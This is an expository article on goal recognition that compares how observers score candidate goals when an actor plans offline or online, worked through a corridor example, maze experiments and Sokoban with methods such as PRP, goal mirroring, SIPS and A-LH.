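# Offline and online planning assumptions in goal recognition

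## What does an observer have to assume about how an actor plans?

In goal recognition, an *observer* infers from an *actor's* actions which of several possible goals the actor is pursuing. Either may be a person or a program. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes goal recognition as an inverse problem because it reasons from actions to a goal, the reverse of planning. The observer therefore needs some idea of how the actor plans. The actor may plan a whole route before moving (offline planning), or may choose each move after a limited search and replan along the way (online planning).

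An observer's assumption about how an actor plans can change which goal the observer infers. Suppose a person is standing in an office corridor and wants to reach either a meeting room or a kitchen. The meeting room door is four steps to the east and opens only with a badge. The badge is on a desk six steps to the west, and the kitchen is four steps beyond the desk. The person knows all this. She walks east to the door, stops, and turns back.

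If she settled her route in advance, the walk to the door makes no sense for either goal. The badge and the kitchen both lie to the west, so a complete plan for either goal begins with a step west, and the trip to the door and back wastes eight steps whichever goal she has. It gives the observer no reason to prefer one goal to the other. If she plans as she goes, the trip is easy to explain: someone who wants the meeting room sees its door close by, heads for it, and only there works out that the badge has to come first. Someone who wants the kitchen has no comparable reason to walk east. So an observer who assumes online planning favours the meeting room, on evidence that leaves the other observer undecided. (The example sets aside other explanations, such as a change of goal halfway. The standard definition of the problem does the same, with a single true goal behind all the observations.)

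### Bayes' rule for goals

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, define a goal-recognition problem by four ingredients. There is a planning domain, meaning the possible states, the starting state, and the available actions with their effects and costs. There is a set of candidate goals, a prior probability for each goal, and a sequence of observations. In their version each observation pairs an action with the time the actor took to choose it, though most earlier work uses actions alone. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

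P(goal | observations) ∝ P(goal) × P(observations | goal)

The term on the left is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the observed behaviour. P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before any behaviour is observed. P(observations | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed behaviour if the actor has that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then divides each product by their total so that the posteriors add up to one.

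Zhang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Planning and Goal Recognition in Humans and Machines*, gives an example in which a child sees a friend reach for an apple and considers two possible goals, eating it and baking a pie. The priors are 0.7 for eating and 0.3 for baking. The probability of reaching for an apple is 0.9 if the friend wants to eat it and 0.5 if the friend wants to bake, since a baker might reach for other ingredients first. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.63 and 0.15, and dividing these by their total, 0.78, gives posteriors of 81% for eating and 19% for baking.

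The same calculation can be done with odds. The prior odds of eating against baking are 7 to 3 and the likelihood ratio is 9 to 5, so multiplying them gives posterior odds of 4.2 to 1. An observation changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio. In the corridor, an observer who assumes a complete plan finds the walk to the door very improbable under both goals, but equally improbable, so the ratio is one and the posterior equals the prior.

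In the apple case the 0.9 and the 0.5 are given, but for a longer run of moves the observer has to calculate the probabilities. To do that, the observer must assume a way of planning as well as a goal, because a goal alone does not fix the probability of any move. The full likelihood is therefore P(observations | goal, way of planning). Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* that when the priors are given as part of the problem, only the likelihood has to be estimated. Most researchers also give every goal the same prior, so two observers who watch the same behaviour can disagree only about the likelihood.

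### Offline and online planning

Offline planning means computing a complete plan, or a rule for every situation, before the first move. Online planning means choosing the next move or moves before finding a complete path to the goal, then planning again during execution. Zhang makes the same distinction between classical planners, which search until they have a complete path, and online planners, which can act before they have one.

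Offline planning can be flexible, because an offline planner may produce a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025), a survey of robot planning systems, makes this distinction. A robot with a policy only has to look up its next action. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) likewise describes offline methods as fixing the best action for all possible situations before execution begins. On large problems, these methods often need more than an hour of computation, and a small change in how the environment behaves can mean hours or days of recomputing.

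Suppose the person in the corridor has a policy and ends up four steps east by accident. Her policy already specifies walking west from there, so turning back at the door is consistent with offline planning. But the policy cannot easily explain the four deliberate steps she actually took to get there.

An online planner is defined only by moving before it has a complete path, so it need not keep revising its plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an actor who searches for a while, commits to a partial plan, and follows it without further thought until it runs out or something unforeseen happens. The actor then searches again for the next part of the plan. If every part happens to lie on the shortest route, the actor's path is the same as an offline planner's.

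*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) proves a related result using a broader definition, which counts an agent as online if it interleaves observing and acting. For every offline planner, some online agent does at least as well if it is allowed enough moves, because it can read the task, compute the whole plan internally and then carry it out step by step. In the paper's tests of agents built on language models, however, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to hand in a complete plan, but only 40% when it could act step by step. In the step-by-step setting, agents mostly acted without inspecting the state first.

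Some robots mix offline and online planning. Wertheim and Brafman describe systems that compute a complete plan, carry out one action, and plan again from the new state if the result differs from the predicted one. Such a robot always has a complete plan before it moves, but it also plans during execution. In a puzzle with deterministic rules and the whole board in view, nothing unexpected can happen, so a complete plan never needs repair. An actor with a fixed goal then has to plan again only if its earlier search stopped before finding a complete plan.

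An observer who assumes that an actor plans online still has to choose a *search budget*, the amount of search the actor does before acting. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* examines how an online planner decides when to stay put and deliberate further, and how many actions of a partial plan to commit to. Depending on these decisions, behaviour can range from greedy hill-climbing, which always takes the action that looks best at the moment, to a long deliberate search. If the budget is large enough to reach the goal, the first search yields a complete plan, and online planning is then no different from offline planning.

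### Online actors and online observers

"Online" can also describe the observer. *Online goal recognition* means updating the inferred goal as each observation arrives. Wilken and colleagues define it as a series of ordinary goal-recognition problems, one for each moment, containing only the observations up to that moment. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, give the example of a pedestrian partway across an intersection with four exits, two of which still fit the path so far. An online observer has to keep both exits as candidates without seeing the rest of the walk. How the pedestrian plans is a separate matter. Anschel and Keren's method uses no planner, since it learns from recorded movements how people approach each exit.

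The actor's planning and the observer's updating can therefore vary independently:

| | Observer receives all observations at once | Observer receives observations one by one |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor plans offline** | Plan recognition as planning (PRP) | Goal mirroring; Vered and Kaminka's heuristic recogniser |
| **Actor plans online** | Real-time PRP (Zhang), which also works one step at a time | Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) |

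Ramírez and Geffner's PRP scores goals by comparing the costs of complete plans. Goal mirroring adapts PRP to observations that arrive one by one. Real-time PRP replaces complete plans with estimates made at each step. It fits its table cell only loosely, because it scores each move separately and could equally well process moves as they arrive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built the SIPS algorithm on their model of partial plans.

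Moving along the top row mostly changes the amount of computing. PRP solves two planning problems per goal, so an observer who repeats it at every new observation solves 160 problems for four goals and twenty observations. Goal mirroring computes one ideal plan per goal and reuses it, which reduces the total to 84. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) skips the recalculation when a new observation seems unlikely to change the leading goal, and in the best case solves only four. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) does no new planning during recognition and instead adds up cost differences from one observation of the actor to the next.

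PRP and goal mirroring can give the same answers. Wilken and colleagues ran both on an invented case, a resident of a smart flat walking to the bathroom, and got identical probabilities at every step. Moving down a column, however, changes the likelihood itself.

Part of the confusion may come from SIPS, where both senses of "online" apply. Because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume an actor who plans online, their observer never has to compute a complete plan for each goal in advance. It extends its hypothetical plans only when the actor's steps go beyond them. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) uses "on-line planning" in a different sense, to describe the observer's own calculations. Its observer searches when a judgement requires it, instead of solving every state beforehand, but scores each move by how much it shortens the computed path to the goal. An actor who fits that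 model behaves as if she already knew all the distances, so the method belongs in the top row despite its name.

### Heuristic estimates

An actor who moves before finding a complete path needs some way to tell promising moves from poor ones. The actor can use a *heuristic estimate*, a quick guess at the remaining cost to a goal, made without finding the path. On a grid, a common choice is the Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns between two squares and ignores walls. For the Tower of London, a puzzle about moving balls between pegs, Zhang uses the number of balls not yet in their final places.

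Suppose the meeting room in the corridor is one step beyond its door. An estimate that ignores the lock puts the room five steps from the start, but the true distance is seventeen: six steps to the desk, ten back to the door and one through it. A step east changes the estimate to four and the true distance to eighteen, while a step west changes them to six and sixteen. An actor who looks only a move or two ahead and relies on the estimate will therefore walk east, away from the badge she needs. The estimate and the true distance to the kitchen are both ten steps, and both fall if she steps west.

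Offline planners also use heuristic estimates. The standard search method A\* always explores next the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A\* is guaranteed to find a lowest-cost path, and a crude estimate only makes the search slower. An online planner stops searching early, so errors in the estimate can affect the moves an observer sees.

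Searching further ahead before applying the estimate reduces such errors. The adaptive lookahead planner (A-LH) in Zhang's work keeps searching until one next move looks clearly better than the others. The estimate can also come from offline computation. Ross and colleagues suggest computing a rough policy beforehand and using it to guide the online search.

### The rules of Sokoban

Zhang and colleagues compared models of goal recognition with human judgements in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a warehouse worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. Each of their puzzles has one box. In the goal-recognition version, the board shows two candidate squares, and the observer has to infer which one the worker is aiming for.

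The worker can step onto any adjacent empty square. It can also step onto an adjacent square that holds the box, pushing the box one square further, if the square beyond is empty. The worker cannot pull the box, so to push it west, the worker must stand on its east side, which may require a long walk or be impossible.

A worker can undo a step by walking back, but undoing a push requires reaching the opposite side of the box, which a wall can prevent. Once the box is against an unbroken north wall, the worker cannot get north of it to push it away, so the box can only slide along the wall, and in a corner it cannot move at all.

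A *solvable goal* is one that the actor can reach from the current state. A goal may be unsolvable from the start or become unsolvable after a single careless push. The Manhattan distance doesn't show whether a goal is solvable, because a box can be two squares from a target that it can never reach. Zhang and colleagues used this fact to design their boards. They took puzzles with two solvable goals and moved one goal to a neighbouring or similar square that the box could not reach.

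An actor who plans offline has no complete plan for an unsolvable goal, and therefore nothing to carry out. Classical planning methods exclude such goals from the start. An actor who plans online can begin pursuing an unsolvable goal because an estimate looks favourable, and discover only many moves later that the goal cannot be reached.

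## How does an observer score goals if the actor plans everything first?

An actor who works out a complete plan before moving and wants to save effort will tend to follow one of the least demanding plans for her goal. An observer can therefore score each candidate goal by how much effort the observed behaviour would waste if the actor had that goal, and assign a higher likelihood to goals that imply less waste.

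### Plan recognition as planning

In 2009, Ramírez and Geffner turned this idea into an algorithm, PRP, whose first version gave a yes-or-no answer for each goal. The observer computes the cost of the lowest-cost plan for the goal, then the cost of the lowest-cost plan that also contains the observed actions in order. The goal stays on the list only if the two costs are equal, so a single wasted step can eliminate the true goal.

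Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. For each goal G and observed sequence of actions O, the observer now finds two costs:

- c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in order
- c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not contain them in order

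The cost difference is Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O), and the likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. It is close to one when avoiding the observed actions would cost much more than taking them, one half when the costs are equal, and close to zero when taking them would cost much more. The formula comes from giving a plan of cost c the weight e^(−βc), so each extra unit of cost makes a plan less likely by the same factor. The likelihood is the weight of the best plan that fits the observations, divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the best plan that does not fit them.

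The parameter β is a positive number that sets how strongly the observer expects the actor to care about cost. If the plan that matches the observations costs two units more than the alternative, the likelihood is 0.12 with β = 1 and 0.45 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, every likelihood approaches one half and the observer learns nothing from the actor's behaviour. With a very large β, any waste practically rules out a goal, much as in the 2009 version.

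Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the change with an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals. Its path doesn't fit a lowest-cost plan for any goal, so the 2009 version would reject all six. After six moves, the path so far costs 3.2 units more than the best alternative if the agent wants goal A, but only 0.8 more if it wants goal C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so C is more than seven times as probable as A if the priors are equal.

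By comparing against plans that avoid the observations, PRP can distinguish goals that a comparison with the optimal plan would score equally. Suppose an actor who can move only horizontally or vertically takes a first step up. One goal is straight above her, and two others are above and to the sides. The step is on a shortest path to all three. She could have reached either side goal in the same number of steps by starting sideways, but avoiding the step up would have added two steps to her path to the middle goal. With β = 1, PRP therefore gives the step a likelihood of 0.88 under the middle goal and 0.5 under each side goal.

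Ramírez and Geffner add a fact to the planning problem that becomes true once the observed actions have occurred in order. For each goal, they run an ordinary planner twice, once to reach the goal with that fact true and once with it false. This can still be slow. On a block-stacking puzzle with twenty candidate goals, and so forty planning problems, a planner that guarantees optimal plans took between 20 and 35 minutes. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took about 53 seconds but identified the goal less reliably.

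The method also ignores how many good plans there are. Suppose a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observed actions. Counting plans would give a likelihood of one quarter, but PRP gives one half because it compares only the best plan that contains the observed actions with the best plan that doesn't. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes a variant by Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea that finds the best several plans for each goal and adds up their probabilities.

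Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, instead simplified the calculation. They subtract the cost of the cheapest plan overall, which the observer has to compute only once per goal. They prove that this gives the same cost difference except when every cheapest plan contains the observations, as with the goal straight above. For navigation, they also prove that the ranking of the goals depends only on where the actor started and where she is now. The cost of her path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out of the comparison. If a traveller criss-crosses an airport for coffee and a newspaper, the observer will rank the departure gates as if she had walked straight to her present position.

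### The corridor again

In the corridor, the walk to the locked door and back lengthens the route to the meeting room from 17 steps to 25 and the route to the kitchen from 10 to 18. Because both increase by 8 steps, PRP with β = 1 gives both goals a likelihood of about 0.0003, and their relative probability doesn't change.

This result assumes that the observer has watched from the start, so the four steps must come first in any plan. Ramírez and Geffner's definition allows for missing observations, so the observed actions need only appear somewhere in the plan, in the right order. The best plan for the meeting room contains the steps from the starting point to the door, on the way back from the desk. An observer who may have missed the beginning could suppose that the actor already has the badge. PRP would then give the meeting room a likelihood of one, since nobody can reach it without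 taking those steps, and the kitchen would stay at 0.0003. The two observers reach opposite conclusions under the same planning assumption, so a comparison of offline and online models has to treat missing observations the same way in both.

### Noise in single actions

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) is a cognitive science paper that seeks to explain how people read each other's behaviour. It describes the actor's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, where each action leads (perhaps only with some probability), and what it costs. In the paper's mazes, an actor can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay put. Staying put or moving straight costs 1, and moving diagonally costs √2.

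For each goal, the observer first solves the whole maze, finding the expected remaining cost from every square. An earlier version, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, does this by value iteration, a method that repeatedly updates each square's cost from the costs of the squares it leads to until the numbers settle. The solution gives the actor a policy. The observer then adds action noise:

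P(a | s, G) ∝ e^(−β C(s, a, G))

Here C(s, a, G) is the expected total cost of reaching goal G if the actor takes action a in state s and then continues towards G. The model assumes Boltzmann noise, so the lowest-cost action is the most probable, and an action's probability falls exponentially as its expected cost rises. For each goal, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions to get their likelihood, then uses Bayes' rule to combine that likelihood with the goal's prior probability.

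The parameter β again controls tolerance for waste, but Baker and colleagues apply it at every step, whereas PRP applies it once, to the cost of whole plans. In the corridor, a step east leaves the actor two steps worse off than a step west, whichever goal she has. With β = 1, she goes east 12% of the time if she chooses only between those two directions and makes no later slips. Four such steps in a row have a probability of about 1 in 5,000 under either goal, so this observer is also undecided.

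Both methods tolerate detours that the 2009 version of PRP would not, but tolerating a detour doesn't explain it. Boltzmann noise treats the four steps as separate errors and doesn't explain why they all lead to the meeting room door. Lowering β makes these errors less surprising, but it also makes sensible moves less informative. Baker and colleagues note that a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely.

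Solving for every state also takes a lot of computation. Their mazes have 153 squares, which is manageable, but the number of states grows very fast in a puzzle with many movable objects. Ramírez and Geffner cite this as a limit of the approach, since PRP searches for only two plans per goal.

### Three experiments with mazes

Baker and colleagues compared four versions of their model with human judgements. All four use the same solved mazes and the same action noise, but differ in what they allow a goal to be:

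- In the single-goal model, the actor pursues one goal throughout.
- In the goal-switching model, the actor may change goals after any action, with a fixed probability γ.
- In the subgoal model, the actor may have to pass through some intermediate square first.
- In the last-move model, γ is set to its maximum, so only the most recent action counts.

Before each new move, the goal-switching observer shifts some probability from every goal to the others, in case the actor has changed goals. She then weighs the move as usual. Old evidence therefore fades, and it fades faster when γ is high.

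In the first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of "aliens" walking towards one of three marked goals, around a wall or through a gap in it. The animation stopped partway and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw up to four complete journeys and predicted whether the alien would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, cross-validated so that models with more parameters have no automatic advantage.

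| Model | Current goal | Goal at an earlier point | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal switching | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

Much of the difference in the first experiment came from a small group of animations. In these, an alien might walk around the wall even though a gap offered a shortcut to goal B. Participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest steps fitted both equally well, so they were evidently using the earlier part of the path. The last-move model rated A and B about equally. When the alien then turned towards B, participants and the goal-switching model immediately rated B more likely, while the single-goal model still rated A more likely.

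In the third experiment, participants had reason to infer subgoals. When several journeys bent through the same square and no wall forced them to, participants expected the next journey to bend there too. The goal-switching model could represent each bend only as a change of goal, so it predicted more erratic behaviour in future.

These high correlations are good evidence that people compare an actor's moves with the efficient routes to each goal, but not that people assume offline planning, because all four models assume it. The mazes would also make it hard to tell offline from online planning. They have no locked doors or irreversible moves, so an actor who searched only a little way ahead would often take the same route as one who planned everything first. When an alien took the long way round to B, the best-fitting model explained the detour as a change of goal. An alien that overlooked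 the gap would take the same path, but none of the models allowed for an actor who plans badly.

### Goal mirroring

Vered, Kaminka and Biham (2016), in *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, score each goal by a ratio of costs instead of a difference. At each new observation, the observer adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of a fresh plan from the actor's current position to the goal. She then compares the total with the cost of an ideal plan, computed before the actor moved:

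score(G) = cost of the ideal plan / (cost of the path so far + cost of the rest)

Dividing each score by the total over all goals turns the scores into probabilities. An actor who has wasted nothing scores one.

The observer reruns the planner after every step only to compute the cost of the remaining journey. The score still compares the actor's whole journey with a complete, optimal plan, and makes no allowance for an actor who searched only part of the way before acting.

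In the corridor, the ratio gives a different answer from PRP. The meeting room scores 17/25, or 0.68, and the kitchen 10/18, or 0.56, which makes the meeting room 55% probable if these are the only goals. An observer who assumes online planning would also favour the meeting room, but for an unrelated reason. Its ratio is higher because eight wasted steps are a smaller share of the longer journey to the meeting room than of the shorter one to the kitchen. Neither score would change if the actor had spent those eight steps walking back and forth at the start.

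Vered and colleagues also compared mirroring with 19 people who watched an object move through a three-dimensional space with six possible goals. Each goal had one efficient path and one with a detour that passed near other goals. On most measures the detours hurt people's performance more than the algorithm's, which the researchers take as a sign that people rely heavily on efficiency. By contrast, *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* reports that people in experiments by Berkovitz often recognised goals quickly from motions that were far from optimal, and more slowly from optimal ones. These findings may be compatible, because a detour past the wrong goals misleads observers, while an exaggerated swerve towards the right one reveals it early, even though it wastes effort.

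Vered and Kaminka later added a stricter rule to save computing time. The observer permanently discards a goal if the actor's latest movement turns more than a set angle (120 degrees in their tests) away from the planned route to that goal. In the corridor, both planned routes lead west, so a walk east would eliminate both goals.

### Actors who waste moves

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, show that PRP assigns a goal a higher probability as the agent walks in circles, though an observer should presumably become less sure of it. In one of their examples, an agent sets off efficiently towards the first of three goals, then repeatedly loops back to the same square. With β = 0.1, PRP gives that goal a probability of 0.42 on the first visit to the square, 0.47 on the second and 0.48 by the tenth.

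The sigmoid makes the observer more confident when the same waste is added to every goal. When cost differences are low, the curve is near its ceiling and the likelihoods are close together. The added waste moves every goal into the tail of the curve, where the ratios between likelihoods are larger, and dividing by the total turns those larger ratios into greater confidence. Mirroring instead drifts wrongly towards the farthest goal. If an agent only loops at its starting square, which favours none of the three goals, mirroring raises the probability of the farthest one from 0.33 to 0.37 after two loops. With enough equal waste, the farthest goal always overtakes the nearer ones.

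Masters and Sardina replace the sigmoid with an exponential, e^(−βΔ), where β is the highest mirroring score of any goal, raised to a fixed power. This keeps β at one when the actor is on an efficient path to some goal and moves it towards zero when the path is wasteful for every goal. In the looping example, with a power of two, the leading goal's probability falls from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second and 0.34 by the tenth, close to an even split among three goals.

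This corrects the confidence but not the ranking, which is provably always the same as PRP's. In the corridor, the two goals stay tied. The observer can conclude that the actor is behaving inefficiently, but she cannot use the inefficiency to infer which goal the actor has.

### Dead ends and pauses

Masters and Sardina follow the usual convention that a goal with no plan has infinite cost, and they give a goal with an infinite cost difference a probability of zero. Suppose a worker in Sokoban pushes the box steadily towards one marked square, then pushes it one step too far and jams it against a wall from which it can never reach that square. No plan for that goal now contains the observed pushes, so its likelihood is zero despite the earlier pushes towards it, and the other marked square gets all the probability. If the last push has put both squares out of reach, every likelihood is zero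 and Bayes' rule gives no answer. If a goal was out of reach from the beginning, both of its costs are infinite and their difference is undefined.

Boltzmann noise gives some probability to any detour from which the actor can recover, but it doesn't help when a push makes the goal unreachable, because that push has infinite cost and e^(−β × ∞) is zero for every positive β. A modeller could replace infinity with a large finite penalty, but the inferred goal would then depend on the size of the penalty. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only goals that the actor can achieve in the given environment.

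Pauses are a smaller problem. Many planning models have no action for standing still, so a pause does not appear in the observations. In the mazes, staying put for a turn adds one unit to the cost of reaching any goal, so it is almost equally likely under each goal and barely changes the odds. These likelihoods assume that the actor has finished planning before she moves. If she stops for ten seconds in front of a locked door, an observer using them can treat the delay as waste or ignore it, but cannot treat it as a sign that she is working out what to do next.

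## How does an observer score goals if the actor plans while acting?

An actor who plans while acting may take a poor step because she stopped searching too soon. Her moves depend on how far she searched, which the observer cannot see. The observer can still work out the likelihood of the observed moves given a goal by considering the searches an actor with that goal might have made and how often those searches would lead to those moves.

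Two models do this in detail: the partial-plan actor of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and Zhang's adaptive lookahead planner, A-LH.

### A random search budget

The actor in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model starts by drawing a search budget η, the largest number of states she will examine before acting. Examining a state means working out which states she could reach from it with one action. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution:

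P(η = n) = C(n + r − 1, n) × qⁿ × (1 − q)ʳ

Here C(n + r − 1, n) is the number of ways to choose n items out of n + r − 1. The budget is the number of states an actor examines if she chooses to examine another with probability q each time and stops the r-th time she declines. In most of the tests, r is 2 and q is 0.95, which gives an average budget of 38 states and a most likely budget of 18 or 19. Very short and very long searches are both rare. If r were 1, the most likely budget would be zero whatever the value of q.

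She then runs a noisy version of A\*. Instead of always taking the state with the lowest total of cost so far, c(s), and estimated remaining cost, h(s, g), she chooses the next state s at random, with probability

P(s) ∝ e^(−f(s, g)/γ), where f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

The parameter γ sets the amount of search noise. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state whose total is one unit higher than another's is about 22,000 times less likely to come next, so the search is nearly deterministic except when totals tie.

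When the budget runs out, the path to the last state the actor selected becomes her partial plan. She follows it without action noise and draws a new budget when the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

In the corridor, suppose the actor wants the meeting room and her estimate ignores the lock. Every square on the way to the door has a total of 5, because each step east adds one to the number of steps taken and takes one off the estimate. The first square to the west has a total of 7, so her search runs east to the locked door before it turns west. Her plan leads east with a budget of one to four states and west with a larger one. With 21 states, she finds the complete route.

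Under the usual settings, this actor walks all the way to the door about 1% of the time. This rises to about 10% if q is 0.8, which makes the average budget only eight states. An actor who wants the kitchen almost never goes there. For her, the first square to the east has a total of 12, compared with 10 for the first square to the west, so the eastern square is nearly 500 million times less likely to come next.

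The walk to the door is therefore unusual even under the meeting room goal, because most actors would have searched far enough to think of the badge. But it is vastly more probable under that goal than under the kitchen goal, so it strongly favours the meeting room.

### Summing over hidden plans

The corridor is simple enough to list the possible searches by hand. In general, the observer needs the sum

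P(g | o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(g) × Σ Π P(o′ | s′) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s, p) × P(p | s, p₋, g)

The product runs over the moments observed so far, and the sum runs over every combination of plans, actions and states the actor might have gone through. From right to left, the factors describe the actor either keeping her previous plan p₋ or extending it to p, taking the action a that the plan gives for state s, arriving in state s′, and producing the observation o′. A goal scores well if many of its probable plans lead to something like the observed behaviour.

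That sum is far too large to calculate in most puzzles, so SIPS approximates it with a set of weighted hypotheses, called *particles*. Each particle is an imaginary actor with a goal, a plan so far, and a current state. The algorithm draws the goals from the prior, gives every particle the same weight, and then does the following as observations arrive:

1. It extends each particle by one move. If the imaginary actor's plan already covers this moment, she just takes the next action. Otherwise she draws a budget and searches for the next part of the plan.
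2. It reweights each particle by the probability of the new observation, given where the imaginary actor now is.
3. It resamples if a few particles hold most of the weight, drawing a new set in proportion to the weights. Poor hypotheses tend to disappear and good ones to be copied.
4. It rejuvenates the new set by proposing random changes, so that the copies don't all stay the same.

Reweighting allows for some error in what the observer sees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each coordinate. If two imaginary actors start with equal weight, one that is a square away from the observed actor ends up with about 1/3,000 of the weight of one in the right place. For yes-or-no facts, such as whether the actor has a key, they assume a 5% chance of error.

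Rejuvenation proposes one of two changes to a particle. The first gives it a new goal, favouring goals that look close to the actor's present position, and simulates a new history for it. This can bring back a goal that resampling had eliminated. The second keeps the goal but replans from about the point where the simulated actor diverged from the observed one. A standard acceptance rule (Metropolis–Hastings) then compares how well the old and new histories fit the observations, correcting for how likely the algorithm is to propose each.

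The corridor shows why this step is needed. Suppose SIPS starts with 30 particles for each goal. Each imaginary actor who wants the meeting room has a 1% chance of walking to the door, so there is a 73% chance that none of the 30 does. If none does, all the imaginary actors walk west whatever their goal, and their weights fall equally. The observer then learns nothing about the goal, although the exact sum strongly favours the meeting room. Replanning from the start of the walk gives the algorithm more chances to sample a short search.

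Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used 30 particles per goal, with rejuvenation, for paths with backtracking or irreversible mistakes. For their larger tests of accuracy and speed, they used 10 particles per goal and left out rejuvenation because it is hard to tune and requires extra planning.

### Searching until one move stands out

A-LH builds a search tree from the current state before each move, without drawing a budget in advance. Zhang first developed it for the Tower of London puzzle, with a fixed stopping threshold.

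Each round of search starts at the current state and works down the tree. At every state it passes, A-LH follows the action a with the highest value of

−cₐ + √(log n / nₐ)

where cₐ is the estimated remaining cost after that action, n is the number of times the search has visited the state, and nₐ is the number of times it has tried the action there. The square root is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so A-LH sometimes checks a move that looks poor. When it reaches a state it hasn't examined, it adds that state's successors, each with a heuristic estimate. It then corrects the estimates higher up the tree, setting each to the lowest estimate among the state's successors plus the cost of one action.

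The search ends when the estimates for the two best first moves differ by more than a threshold, which Zhang sets at one, or when it reaches the goal. An example in the thesis has three possible first moves:

| States examined | Estimate for move 1 | Estimate for move 2 | Estimate for move 3 | Gap between best two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
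| 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Move 1 looks best at first, but the states that follow it have estimates of 5 and 6, so its estimate rises to 6. A state beyond move 2 has an estimate of 3, which leaves move 2 at 4. Looking beyond move 3 raises its estimate to 6. Move 2 now has the lowest estimate by two, and the search ends after examining four states.

A-LH then chooses a move with a softmax rule, which amounts to Boltzmann noise on the estimates. If each extra unit of cost divides a move's probability by e, move 2 has a 79% chance and the others 11% each. The number of states examined, here four, stands in for thinking time.

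With a fixed threshold, the amount of search hardly varies between runs from the same state. People's thinking times vary a good deal, and Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2023), in *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, made the stopping point random. After examining n states, their version of A-LH stops with probability

P(stop) = n / (n + I × K × e^(−n/I))

where K is a constant and I measures how close the decision is:

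I = v₁ / ((1 + ε) × v₂ − v₁)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the estimated costs of the best and second-best moves, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when they tie. In the experiments, K is 10,000 and ε is 0.2. With these values, the chance of stopping reaches one half after about 7.2 × I states. If the two best moves both cost 5, I is 5 and the chance reaches one half after about 36 states. If they cost 5 and 10, it reaches one half after about five states. The actor therefore pauses longer when the two best moves are close in estimated cost, even if it ends up making the same move.

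This version also averages the estimates from all visits that pass through a state, whereas the earlier one keeps only the best estimate. Zhang's thesis gives an example with K = 10 and ε = 0, using rewards instead of costs, so higher values are better and I is v₁ / (v₁ − v₂). The three moves start with values of 5, 3 and 1, and the chance of stopping is 6%. The search then looks beyond the best move and finds states worth 5 and 8. Averaging these with the original 5 raises the move's value to 6, which widens its lead and increases the chance of stopping to 21%.

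After the next state, the second-best value falls to 2 and the chance of stopping jumps to 60%. Then the third move's value rises to 3, which makes the choice closer again, so the chance of stopping stays at 60% despite the longer search. It reaches 75% after the fifth state. An actor in this position would still be searching after four states about 12% of the time.

### From simulated actors to likelihoods

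A-LH has no simple formula for the probability of a move, but an observer can estimate it by running A-LH many times and counting how often the move occurs. For their Sokoban boards, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 actors for each candidate goal. They scored only the third move of each three-move observed sequence, because the first two are forced unless the worker backtracks. If 80 of the 100 simulated actors with goal A push the box left, and only 20 of those with goal B do, an observed push to the left favours A by four to one.

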